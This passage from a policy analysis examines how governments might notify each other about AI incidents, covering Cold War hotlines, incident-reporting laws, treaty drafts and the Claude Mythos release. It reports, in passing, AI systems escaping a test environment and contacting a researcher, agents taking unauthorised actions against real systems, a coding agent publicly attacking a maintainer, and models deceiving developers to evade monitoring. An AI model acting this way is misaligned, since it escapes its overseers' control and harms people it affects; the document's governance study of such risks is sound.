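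Both governments also seem to see a shared danger. Karson and Koh note that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, and that this had shown the Chinese how powerful the technology was.

The Kimi case also shows a gap in Bessent's November formula, under which each country would alert the other to incidents involving *its own* models. Kimi and the data were both Chinese, but the data ended up with an American company, which may well have known about the problem before anyone in Beijing did. A good channel would let either government report incidents it finds, whoever made the model.

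### What earlier rivals told each other

The United States and the Soviet Union tried both communication channels and duties to notify during the Cold War. Their record and one refused call between Washington and Beijing give some idea of what to expect from a US–China channel for AI incidents.

| Arrangement | Was notice owed? | Was it given? |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | No | Yes, in some crises |
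| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | Yes, but only if the incident could risk nuclear war | Not for two serious false alarms; yes for a submarine accident that the duty may not have covered |
| US–Soviet agreement on missile launches, 1988 | Yes, at least 24 hours ahead | Yes, routinely |
| US call to China after the balloon incident, 2023 | No duty to take the call | China declined it |

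The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. It was a teleprinter link, and operators at both ends tested it every hour. Neither side had to use it. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the eastern Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. The Soviet fleet was nearby and might otherwise have misread the flight. An AI channel would have a purpose close to this. The hotline worked in this case without a duty to notify because Johnson wanted Kosygin to know what the aircraft were doing.

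The 1971 agreement added a duty for each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side also had to notify the other immediately if a warning system detected unidentified objects and this could create the same risk. Each government judged the risk for itself, as states do under the Early Notification Convention.

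The duty did little when the warning systems failed. In November 1979 a training program made American computers show a massive Soviet attack. Washington did not report the error to Moscow, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a worried message after the news became public. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, and the incident did not become public until the 1990s. Each government could argue that a computer error was not an "unidentified object", or that the danger had passed before there was anything to report. These are the closest precedents for an AI accident, since in both cases a machine malfunctioned where the other side could not see it, and its owners were embarrassed.

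Moscow was more open in October 1986, when an explosion in a missile tube crippled the submarine K-219 near Bermuda. It informed Washington within about a day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The 1971 duty may not have applied, because the accident was unlikely to start a war. But the submarine had surfaced in waters that American forces watched closely, so silence would not have hidden the accident. It would also have been embarrassing, because governments had adopted the Early Notification Convention only a week earlier.

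Under the 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia each give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected landing area. The messages go through permanent centres in the two capitals. This has been the most reliable of the arrangements. Even after suspending its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in February 2023, Russia said it would keep sending the notices. In November 2024, it warned Washington about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, although the agreement does not cover missiles of that range.

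Launch notices are easy to give for reasons that mostly do not apply to AI accidents. A launch is planned, so the sender has time to write the notice. Satellites would detect the launch anyway, and the other side could mistake an unannounced launch for an attack. The sender follows a fixed form and admits no fault. By contrast, the loss of a model is unplanned, other states may be unable to detect it, and reporting it means admitting a failure.

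China's record with the United States is less encouraging. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a call. No agreement required the minister to answer. China had not warned Washington about the balloon either. It said the balloon was a civilian weather craft blown off course, but it should arguably still have given notice, since international aviation rules require a state's permission before a large unmanned balloon crosses its territory.

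Karson and Koh describe a pattern of unanswered American calls, including after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defence telephone link takes 48 hours' notice to arrange, which would be too slow to help against an AI agent spreading through a network. China has tended to treat talking as a concession it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when the United States has most wanted to use the line.

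Civilian hosts might protect an AI channel from some of this, but an incident serious enough to look like an attack would soon involve the armed forces. In September, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The AI channel would be safer if the governments promised at least to acknowledge every message. That promise would commit them to much less than a duty to warn, but under it the refusals of 1999, 2001 and 2023 would have breached an agreement.

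### What other countries get

The channel gives other countries no right to information. An alert would pass between the United States and China, with no organisation like the IAEA to relay it to other countries. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in Kenya, the channel would not oblige either government to tell Kenya. Australia would not have learned about the Medicare portal through it.

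In September 2024, for example, China fired an intercontinental missile into the South Pacific. It gave advance notice to the United States, which might otherwise have mistaken the test for an attack. No agreement between the two countries required this notice, and the Pentagon welcomed it. Kiribati, a small island state much closer to where the missile came down, complained that nobody had told it.

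Other countries would still benefit if the line prevented a war or helped to contain a stolen model before criminals everywhere could use it. The line might also help them prove that a state had a duty to warn them. Under *Corfu Channel*, that duty depends on what the state knows, which is hard for an outsider to prove. An alert from Washington to Beijing about an American model would be evidence that the US government knew of the danger by that date. If the model then damaged systems in Brazil, Brazil could ask why it had not been warned. But Brazil would first have to learn of the alert, and the plan for reporting within 48 hours would keep such messages confidential.

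George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. Karson and Koh would leave room for more participants later. For now, the politics are against expansion, since Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments could make a more modest addition without a global body, by agreeing that whenever an alert concerns computer systems in a third country, the state of origin also sends that country the technical details.

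## AI incident reporting laws and proposals for an international duty

A government can warn other countries only about AI incidents it knows of, and the developer usually knows first. Incident reporting laws require developers to tell an authority. The European Union and California have such laws, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Australia is planning one. EU members share reports with each other, but otherwise none of the laws in the table requires an authority to warn a foreign government.

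| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Can it go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | The member state where the incident happened, which tells the European Commission | Yes, within the EU; optional for some other countries |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | Same as above |
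| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or law enforcement in urgent cases | The state may tell the US government |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The state's financial services department | No apparent duty |

### The European Union

Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The company that provides the system must report a serious incident, meaning one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

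- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The company normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add details later.

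If a French company's system causes a death in Italy, the company must tell the Italian authorities, who must immediately inform the Commission. Within the EU, this works much like a duty to warn the affected state, except that the company, not the French government, sends the warning. If the same system causes a death in Morocco, Article 73 does not require anyone to tell Morocco. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only those with which they have confidentiality arrangements.

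Article 73 may produce few reports before December 2027 because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts the article as already in force. The Digital Omnibus, the set of amendments that postponed the duties, also has some providers report directly to the AI Office, the Commission's body for advanced AI, so the affected member state no longer hears from those companies first.

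Article 55 matters more for frontier developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines for the companies that sign it. These match the deadlines in Article 73, but the code also usefully gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model. For companies that decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, the only deadline is "without undue delay".

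### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
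3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can apply before any harm has occurred. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an ordinary report is due within 15 days, and a report to law enforcement is due within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat. Members of the public can also report incidents under *SB 53*, so in principle somebody abroad could alert California.

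Information travels the other way much less easily. The Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The law does not list foreign governments, and even sharing with the federal government is optional. Before sharing a report, officials must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. An American state is also poorly placed to arrange warnings with foreign ministries. A Californian report would therefore probably reach another country only if the federal government received it and chose to send it on.

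Other governments are unlikely to learn much from published information. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public may have no access to the reports and that their consequences are unclear. The Office of Emergency Services' yearly report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, is first due on 1 January 2027. The law calls for anonymised and combined information, so a state affected by an incident might read about it many months later and not recognise it.

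New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its final definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's. Neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion, even to its own regulators, because the agent injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

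### China

China does not appear to have a comparable law for frontier models, but its cybersecurity rules cover some of the same events. Since November 2025, operators of computer networks have had to report serious incidents to the Chinese authorities, in some cases within an hour. The rules would apply if an AI agent from any country brought down a Chinese power company's network, but probably not if a Chinese model did harm only in another country.

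China's Data Security Law could also slow a direct warning from a company. It forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. A Chinese developer that wanted to send its logs to investigators in an affected state might first have to get that approval.

### What the likely victims can demand

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they are much more likely to be affected states than states of origin. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, India, Brazil and Japan, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They checked whether each reporting duty had an authority to receive the report, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report.

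Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany relied on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had no duty. The researchers found 27 reporting provisions in the other ten, but 19 set no consequence and only six gave a fixed deadline. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force required the company that built a model to report a serious incident.

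Many of the provisions use reporting channels that governments had built for other purposes. South Korea has a general AI law, but AI incident reports there go through the financial regulator under voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Using an existing channel saves a government from setting up a new office, but the channel's original reporting criteria still apply. An AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may therefore not trigger a report, however much harm it does.

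The survey covers written rules, so it does not show how often companies report voluntarily. It also came before Australia accepted its review's recommendations. Still, it suggests that few countries could have demanded more from OpenAI than Australia did.

Schwab and colleagues also found that none of these jurisdictions had a body responsible for combining reports from different companies. If the same model failed in a similar way in ten countries, each government might see only one minor incident and miss the pattern.

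### A treaty clause on sharing information

Article 25 of the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI requires the parties to exchange relevant information with each other, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes risks that arise in research or in private companies. The article also encourages parties to include countries outside the treaty in these exchanges. The duty could cover an AI system that manipulates voters in another country, a harm that the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention don't cover.

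The clause is a much weaker warning system than the Early Notification Convention. It has no specific trigger, deadline or list of data to send, and "as appropriate" gives governments wide discretion not to share information. Parties also do not have to apply the AI convention to activities that protect their national security. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and China took no part in negotiating it.

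### Venice, Athens and Manchester

In September 2024, scientists and policy experts met in Venice to discuss how to prevent AI catastrophes. The meeting was part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' account, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the participants. They issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

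The statement proposes emergency preparedness agreements between national AI safety authorities. The authorities would commit to reporting incidents, making contingency plans and setting "tripwires" (warning levels agreed in advance). They would also prepare a joint global plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring the authorities together, and countries could enforce its standards by restricting market access for those that did not comply.

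This proposal is the most ambitious of the recent ones, and its threat to restrict market access might make it enforceable in a way the Early Notification Convention is not. But it does not specify which incidents a government must report, how quickly, or whether the reports go to other states or only to its own safety authority.

The next proposal came from a meeting on serious AI incidents in December 2025, part of that year's Athens Roundtable conference in London. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, 36 experts from 12 countries attended, including people from frontier developers and national AI institutes. One recommendation calls on international institutions to set up secure channels for sharing information about incidents that affect several jurisdictions.

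The participants did not adopt the recommendations by consensus and disagreed about how far countries could harmonise their rules. Most wanted common definitions and shared standards, because companies could otherwise exploit differences between national laws. Others objected that countries differ too much in their tolerance of risk and their ability to respond. The recommended compromise is "interoperability", in which each country keeps its own reporting system but uses formats that others can read. The Future Society also recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. This would limit the number of reports but let companies decide whether to disclose even their most serious near misses.

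Governments discussed AI incident reporting in 2026 but did not agree on an international duty. Tanner and colleagues report that leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies discussed incident sharing at their June summit in Évian, France. An article in *G7 France*, a volume about the summit, had urged them to create a shared reporting mechanism for incidents involving AI agents in critical sectors, as a basis for a joint early warning system. At a United Nations meeting, Costa Rica proposed making national incident reports compatible before the UN's next global dialogue on AI, in May 2027.

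On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would negotiate during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles. Under the second, governments and the public would learn about AI's risks, and developers would be open about what they know and "quick to report incidents". The announcement does not say that a government receiving such a report would have to tell other governments.

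Burnham presented the principles to a parliamentary committee as the start of a conversation, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The details are still open, and Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December. Even a modest G20 commitment would cover the states of origin that matter most, because the group includes the United States and China. But its broad membership also makes a strong commitment less likely, since Trump opposed global AI rules eleven days before Burnham spoke.

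### Eight questions for deciding when to warn other countries

The most detailed proposal for a trigger comes from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They compared AI laws with reporting systems for disease, nuclear accidents, banking, aviation and cyberattacks. From 27 possible criteria, they chose eight and arranged them as a flowchart:

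1. Did AI help to cause the event, and how certain is this?
2. Is the event within the system's scope? Some governments might exclude military uses.
3. Is it on a short list of events that require immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related events with a common cause?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders, and can one country contain it?
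7. Could it cause irreversible harm outside the country where it began?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

An event can lead to one of three outcomes. *Escalation* means an international response, an *alert* means sharing information or offering support, and *no action* means leaving the matter to national authorities. Most events must pass through several questions, but any event on the short list at the third step goes straight to escalation.

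The seventh question deals with uncertainty. If officials cannot yet rule out irreversible harm, they treat the event as highly severe until they know more. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when better information is on its way, it is worth giving up some benefit to preserve the ability to choose later. The same reasoning favors an early warning, which officials can easily cancel if it proves unnecessary, over a delay that could allow irreversible harm.

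Gomez and colleagues left out intent because officials rarely know it in the first hours. A warning could therefore go out before anyone knew whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack.

The framework does not specify which institution would receive a warning or what other governments would have to do. It could help define which events trigger a duty to warn under a treaty, but governments would still need to create that duty and a channel for the warnings.

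### The test on ten incidents

The researchers applied the questions to ten documented incidents. They also varied the facts of each, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalation |
| Thousands of users made sexualised fakes of real people, including children, with the chatbot Grok, at up to about 6,700 images an hour | Escalation |
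| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalation |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news on copies of real news sites | Escalation |
| A Russian network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalation |
| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, revealed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
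| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | No action |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about the violent conversations of a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action |

Four of the five escalated cases, all except the hacking campaign, built up from many small events. A law that assesses incidents one at a time could miss all four. For example, most of the fake images would each look like a matter for local police on its own, and only the total number showed a problem with Grok itself.

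The test also exposed several weaknesses in the framework. The framework discarded the ricin plot at the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may have been correct, since the accused already knew something about toxicology. But investigators may need weeks to examine a suspect's chat history, and the framework could discard a real AI-assisted plot in the meantime.

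The Russian campaigns produced no warning sign in any developer's systems, so they would have gone unreported even if every developer had shared all its data. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media researchers discovered them instead. An international system that received information only from AI companies would also miss such campaigns. The five-level severity scale also lacks suitable categories for manipulation and psychological harm, although these harms were central to several of the escalated cases.

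The sample had only ten cases, and the researchers both designed the questions and judged the answers. The results therefore show that people can apply the framework, but not that different governments would reach the same conclusions. The sample also barely tested the short list for immediate escalation. It included no theft of a frontier model and no clear escape from a developer's control, and the only case about a biological or chemical weapon failed at the first question.

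### Waiting for confirmed harm

The study's most important criticism of existing laws is that their triggers mostly require confirmed harm. The EU's Article 73 applies only once an incident has led to one of its listed harms, and three of California's four definitions also require that harm has occurred. This is a problem because the developer who notices a danger is often not the one who sees the resulting harm. For example, a company can notice that thieves have copied its model, but it cannot see what they do with the copy on their own computers.

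Gomez and colleagues call the first half of this problem "detection asymmetry": early signs are mostly visible to developers, which have the least incentive to report them. They therefore propose three kinds of event that should always trigger immediate escalation:

- An AI system gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Somebody steals the weights of a model that would make serious misuse significantly easier without its safeguards.
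- An AI system evades the control of its frontier developer.

Gomez and Machado single these out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* because there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the event to the harm.

### A stolen model, under the framework and under SB 53

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a Californian company's most capable model on 1 March, and the company discovers the theft the same day. The company's tests have shown that the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software if its safeguards are removed. In October, criminals use the copy to attack a hospital in Brazil, and a patient dies.

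Under the eight-question framework, the theft passes the first step only if that step is read broadly, because people stole the model and the model itself did nothing. Such a theft is clearly meant to pass, since it is on the framework's short list. It passes the second step because the model is commercial, and the third because the company's own test results show that the model could make serious misuse much easier. The framework therefore calls for an international warning in March, before anyone has used the stolen copy.

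Under SB 53, the theft is not yet a critical safety incident in March, because it has not resulted in death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it only shortens the deadline for events that already meet the definition. The duty to report begins only when the company discovers, after the patient's death in October, that its stolen model was involved. The company then has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. That office may tell the federal government, which may tell Brazil.

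If the company had signed the EU's code of practice, the AI Office would have heard by 6 March, but the office would have had no duty to tell Brazil. New York also came close to adopting an early trigger. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required companies to report stolen weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later replaced that wording when they brought the law closer to California's.

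A warning in March would have given Brazil seven months to fix its hospitals' software and watch for the kinds of attack the model could carry out. The warning would have to describe what the model could do and how to recognise its use, but it would not need to reveal how the model worked. A developer could prepare that description before any theft.

### Would early triggers produce too many warnings?

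AI systems misbehave constantly, which is the obvious objection to reporting before harm occurs. If every jailbreak, software flaw and agent that disobeyed instructions led to an international notice, officials would soon overlook the serious notices, as Services Australia at first overlooked OpenAI's email.

Gomez and colleagues avoid most of this problem by keeping the always-notify list to three kinds of event. Any other event must meet a test of severity, spread or irreversibility, and a near miss can lead only to an alert. The list of four diseases in the International Health Regulations works the same way.

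The answer is convincing for stolen weights and weapons assistance, because such events should be rare and a government would want to hear about each one. It is less convincing for systems that evade their developer's control. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten test runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. Several developers disclosed similar events in 2026. If each of these counted as an escape from control, this item could produce more notices than the rest of the list.

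A narrower definition would help. A treaty could require immediate notice when an AI system is running on computers its developer does not control and the developer cannot shut it down. An agent that keeps copying itself from server to server would then lead to a warning to everyone. If an agent entered a foreign website but stopped when its test ended, the affected state would receive an ordinary report.

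The item on stolen weights also needs a clearer threshold, because a company whose model has just been stolen has an incentive to argue that the model was not dangerous enough to report. Developers could remove most of that discretion by classifying each model when they finish testing it and listing those whose theft must be reported, so that after a theft they would only have to check whether the model was on the list.

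## Warning and consulting other governments before a dangerous model is released

A developer usually learns what a new model can do from its own tests, before the public can use it. Its government could use that time to warn other countries or ask for their views on how the company should release the model, much as the Espoo Convention requires for a nuclear reactor. No government appears to have accepted such a duty for AI, and few treaty proposals include one. The question became practical in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Some foreign officials had tested it, but others knew little more than what newspapers had reported.

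### What the treaty proposals require

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty that more detailed protocols would fill in. The protocol on safety would sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world. Companies could build second-tier systems under national licences that meet common standards. Only an international laboratory could build third-tier systems, and nobody could build fourth-tier systems until better safeguards existed. The proposal calls for a "globally representative process" to make decisions about risks that all of humanity bears, but it has no clause requiring a government that licenses a second-tier model to tell other governments or hear their objections.

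In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and added their own. Under their treaty, national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to pause the model's development. This treaty does not require one state to notify another either. Scholefield and colleagues come closest to such a requirement when they note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would probably have to accept one another's results. To do that, the institutes would have to share at least some of their findings.

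The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a short appeal for an international agreement on unacceptable risks by the end of 2026, does not mention notifying or consulting other governments.

Two drafts that aim to stop the development of superintelligence do require advance notice. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Both ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and leave those below 10<sup>22</sup> alone. A government must report any run between the two limits before it starts, and include the training code and an estimate of the computation. The lower limit is modest, since 16 of the Nvidia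 chips common in 2025 would reach it in about a week.

The drafts differ on who receives the report. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* sends it to a new international agency, and the training run may begin if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period repeatedly, though governments can appeal against excessive delays. It keeps the report confidential unless it finds a violation, which it then discloses to all the parties. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing, and a technical body shares information about it with their governments. This draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.

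These are consent rules, which go much further than the duty to consult in *Lake Lanoux*. The second draft would let China veto an American company's training run, and let both countries veto everyone else's. Neither draft's article on training would require anyone to tell a country such as Brazil about a lawful run. The drafts also barely address frontier models about to go on sale. California's SB 53 covers models starting at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, 100 times the drafts' upper limit, so today's most capable models would be illegal to train under either draft.

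The proposals therefore leave out a middle option, in which a government lets its company release a powerful model but must first notify other governments and listen to them. This duty would ask much less of governments than creating an international body to license or ban models. Such a body might seem to make notification unnecessary, but governments are a long way from creating one.

### Testing by foreign safety institutes

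National safety institutes have come closer to prior consultation than the treaty proposals have. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American and British institutes' joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The researchers looked for ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

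This resembles a good Espoo consultation, in which foreign experts examine the project while its design can still change and the developer responds to what they find. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, founded an international network of these institutes in 2024. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own.

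But no treaty gives an institute the right to test a foreign model. Each test depends on the developer's willingness and, as Britain learned in 2026, on the developer's government.

### Who heard about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important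 software, so that they could find and repair flaws first.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic briefed senior American officials before the launch, including some at CISA, the national cyber defence agency. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence, also got access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

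Britain was also well informed, because its AI Security Institute tested the model. The institute published its findings the following Monday. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* quotes its conclusion that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take professionals days. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Britain's AI minister said the government had already acted on the results.

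The rest of Europe knew much less. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked officials from eight national cyber agencies about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's agency said it was in talks with the company. It had learned how the model worked, but German experts had not been able to test it. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, was troubled that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, called for rules on disclosure.

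The Decoder attributes Britain's advantage mostly to capacity. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, can pay them above the usual government rates, and had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had a similar number of staff but had struggled to hire experts. This explanation is plausible, but a country with no institute would still be at a disadvantage, even though its hospitals may run the same operating systems.

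EU law did not clearly apply. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, said the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. According to The Decoder, EU guidelines also count a company's internal use of a model as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. It is doubtful whether that covers a model a company is only testing.

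A duty to notify other states that starts at release could easily start too late. The Next Web reports that during one demonstration Mythos escaped its closed test environment, gained broad access to the internet and emailed the researcher in charge. On the day of the announcement, a small group in a private online forum got access to the model without permission. The danger came from what the model could do, and it existed before any public release. A test result should therefore trigger prior notice, whatever the company plans to do with the model.

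### When Washington restricted access

Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that European Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May, seven weeks after the announcement, to ask for more information and for access.

Two weeks later, on 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day and said it believed the order was a misunderstanding. The order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, while some early American users, including Cisco, kept the older preview version,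 according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

On 26 June the US government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and it lifted the order within three weeks of issuing it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access only in September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

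By then Britain had lost its advantage. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a "protectionist" trend. The British government avoided criticising the company. A government spokesperson, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, said the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and added that "these risks do not stop at national borders". Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from the institute.

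The companies may have had little choice, because the White House had reportedly decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reported on 11 October that the White House was reversing that decision.

These events show why a developer's promise to warn other states is not enough. In the Australian case, a company could warn the affected state faster than its government could. But Anthropic could not have kept a promise to brief ENISA in June if its government had forbidden the briefing. A duty of prior notice would have to bind the state of origin, at least by stopping it from blocking the company's warning.

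*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the American order as a sign that access to frontier AI is becoming a national security matter. The order may also have legal consequences, because the duty to warn in *Corfu Channel* depends on whether a state knew of the danger. A government that restricts a model because it is dangerous would find it hard to argue later that it knew of no danger, although it could still deny that it owed anyone a warning.

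### A model release under the Espoo Convention

Suppose a French company has trained a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview and plans to let anyone download it in three months. France belongs to the Espoo Convention, as does Estonia, whose citizens use digital identity cards for many public services. Kenya does not, but its banks and hospitals run much of the same software.

The procedure would fail at the first step because AI models are not on the Convention's list of projects. France and Estonia could agree to treat the release as a listed project, or the parties could amend the list to include, for example, any model that has broken into a realistic test network without human help. Amending the list would not be enough, because the Convention would still require an environmental effect and a physical origin. A wave of attacks on Estonian hospitals would at least affect health, but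 theft from Estonian banks probably would not count as an environmental effect.

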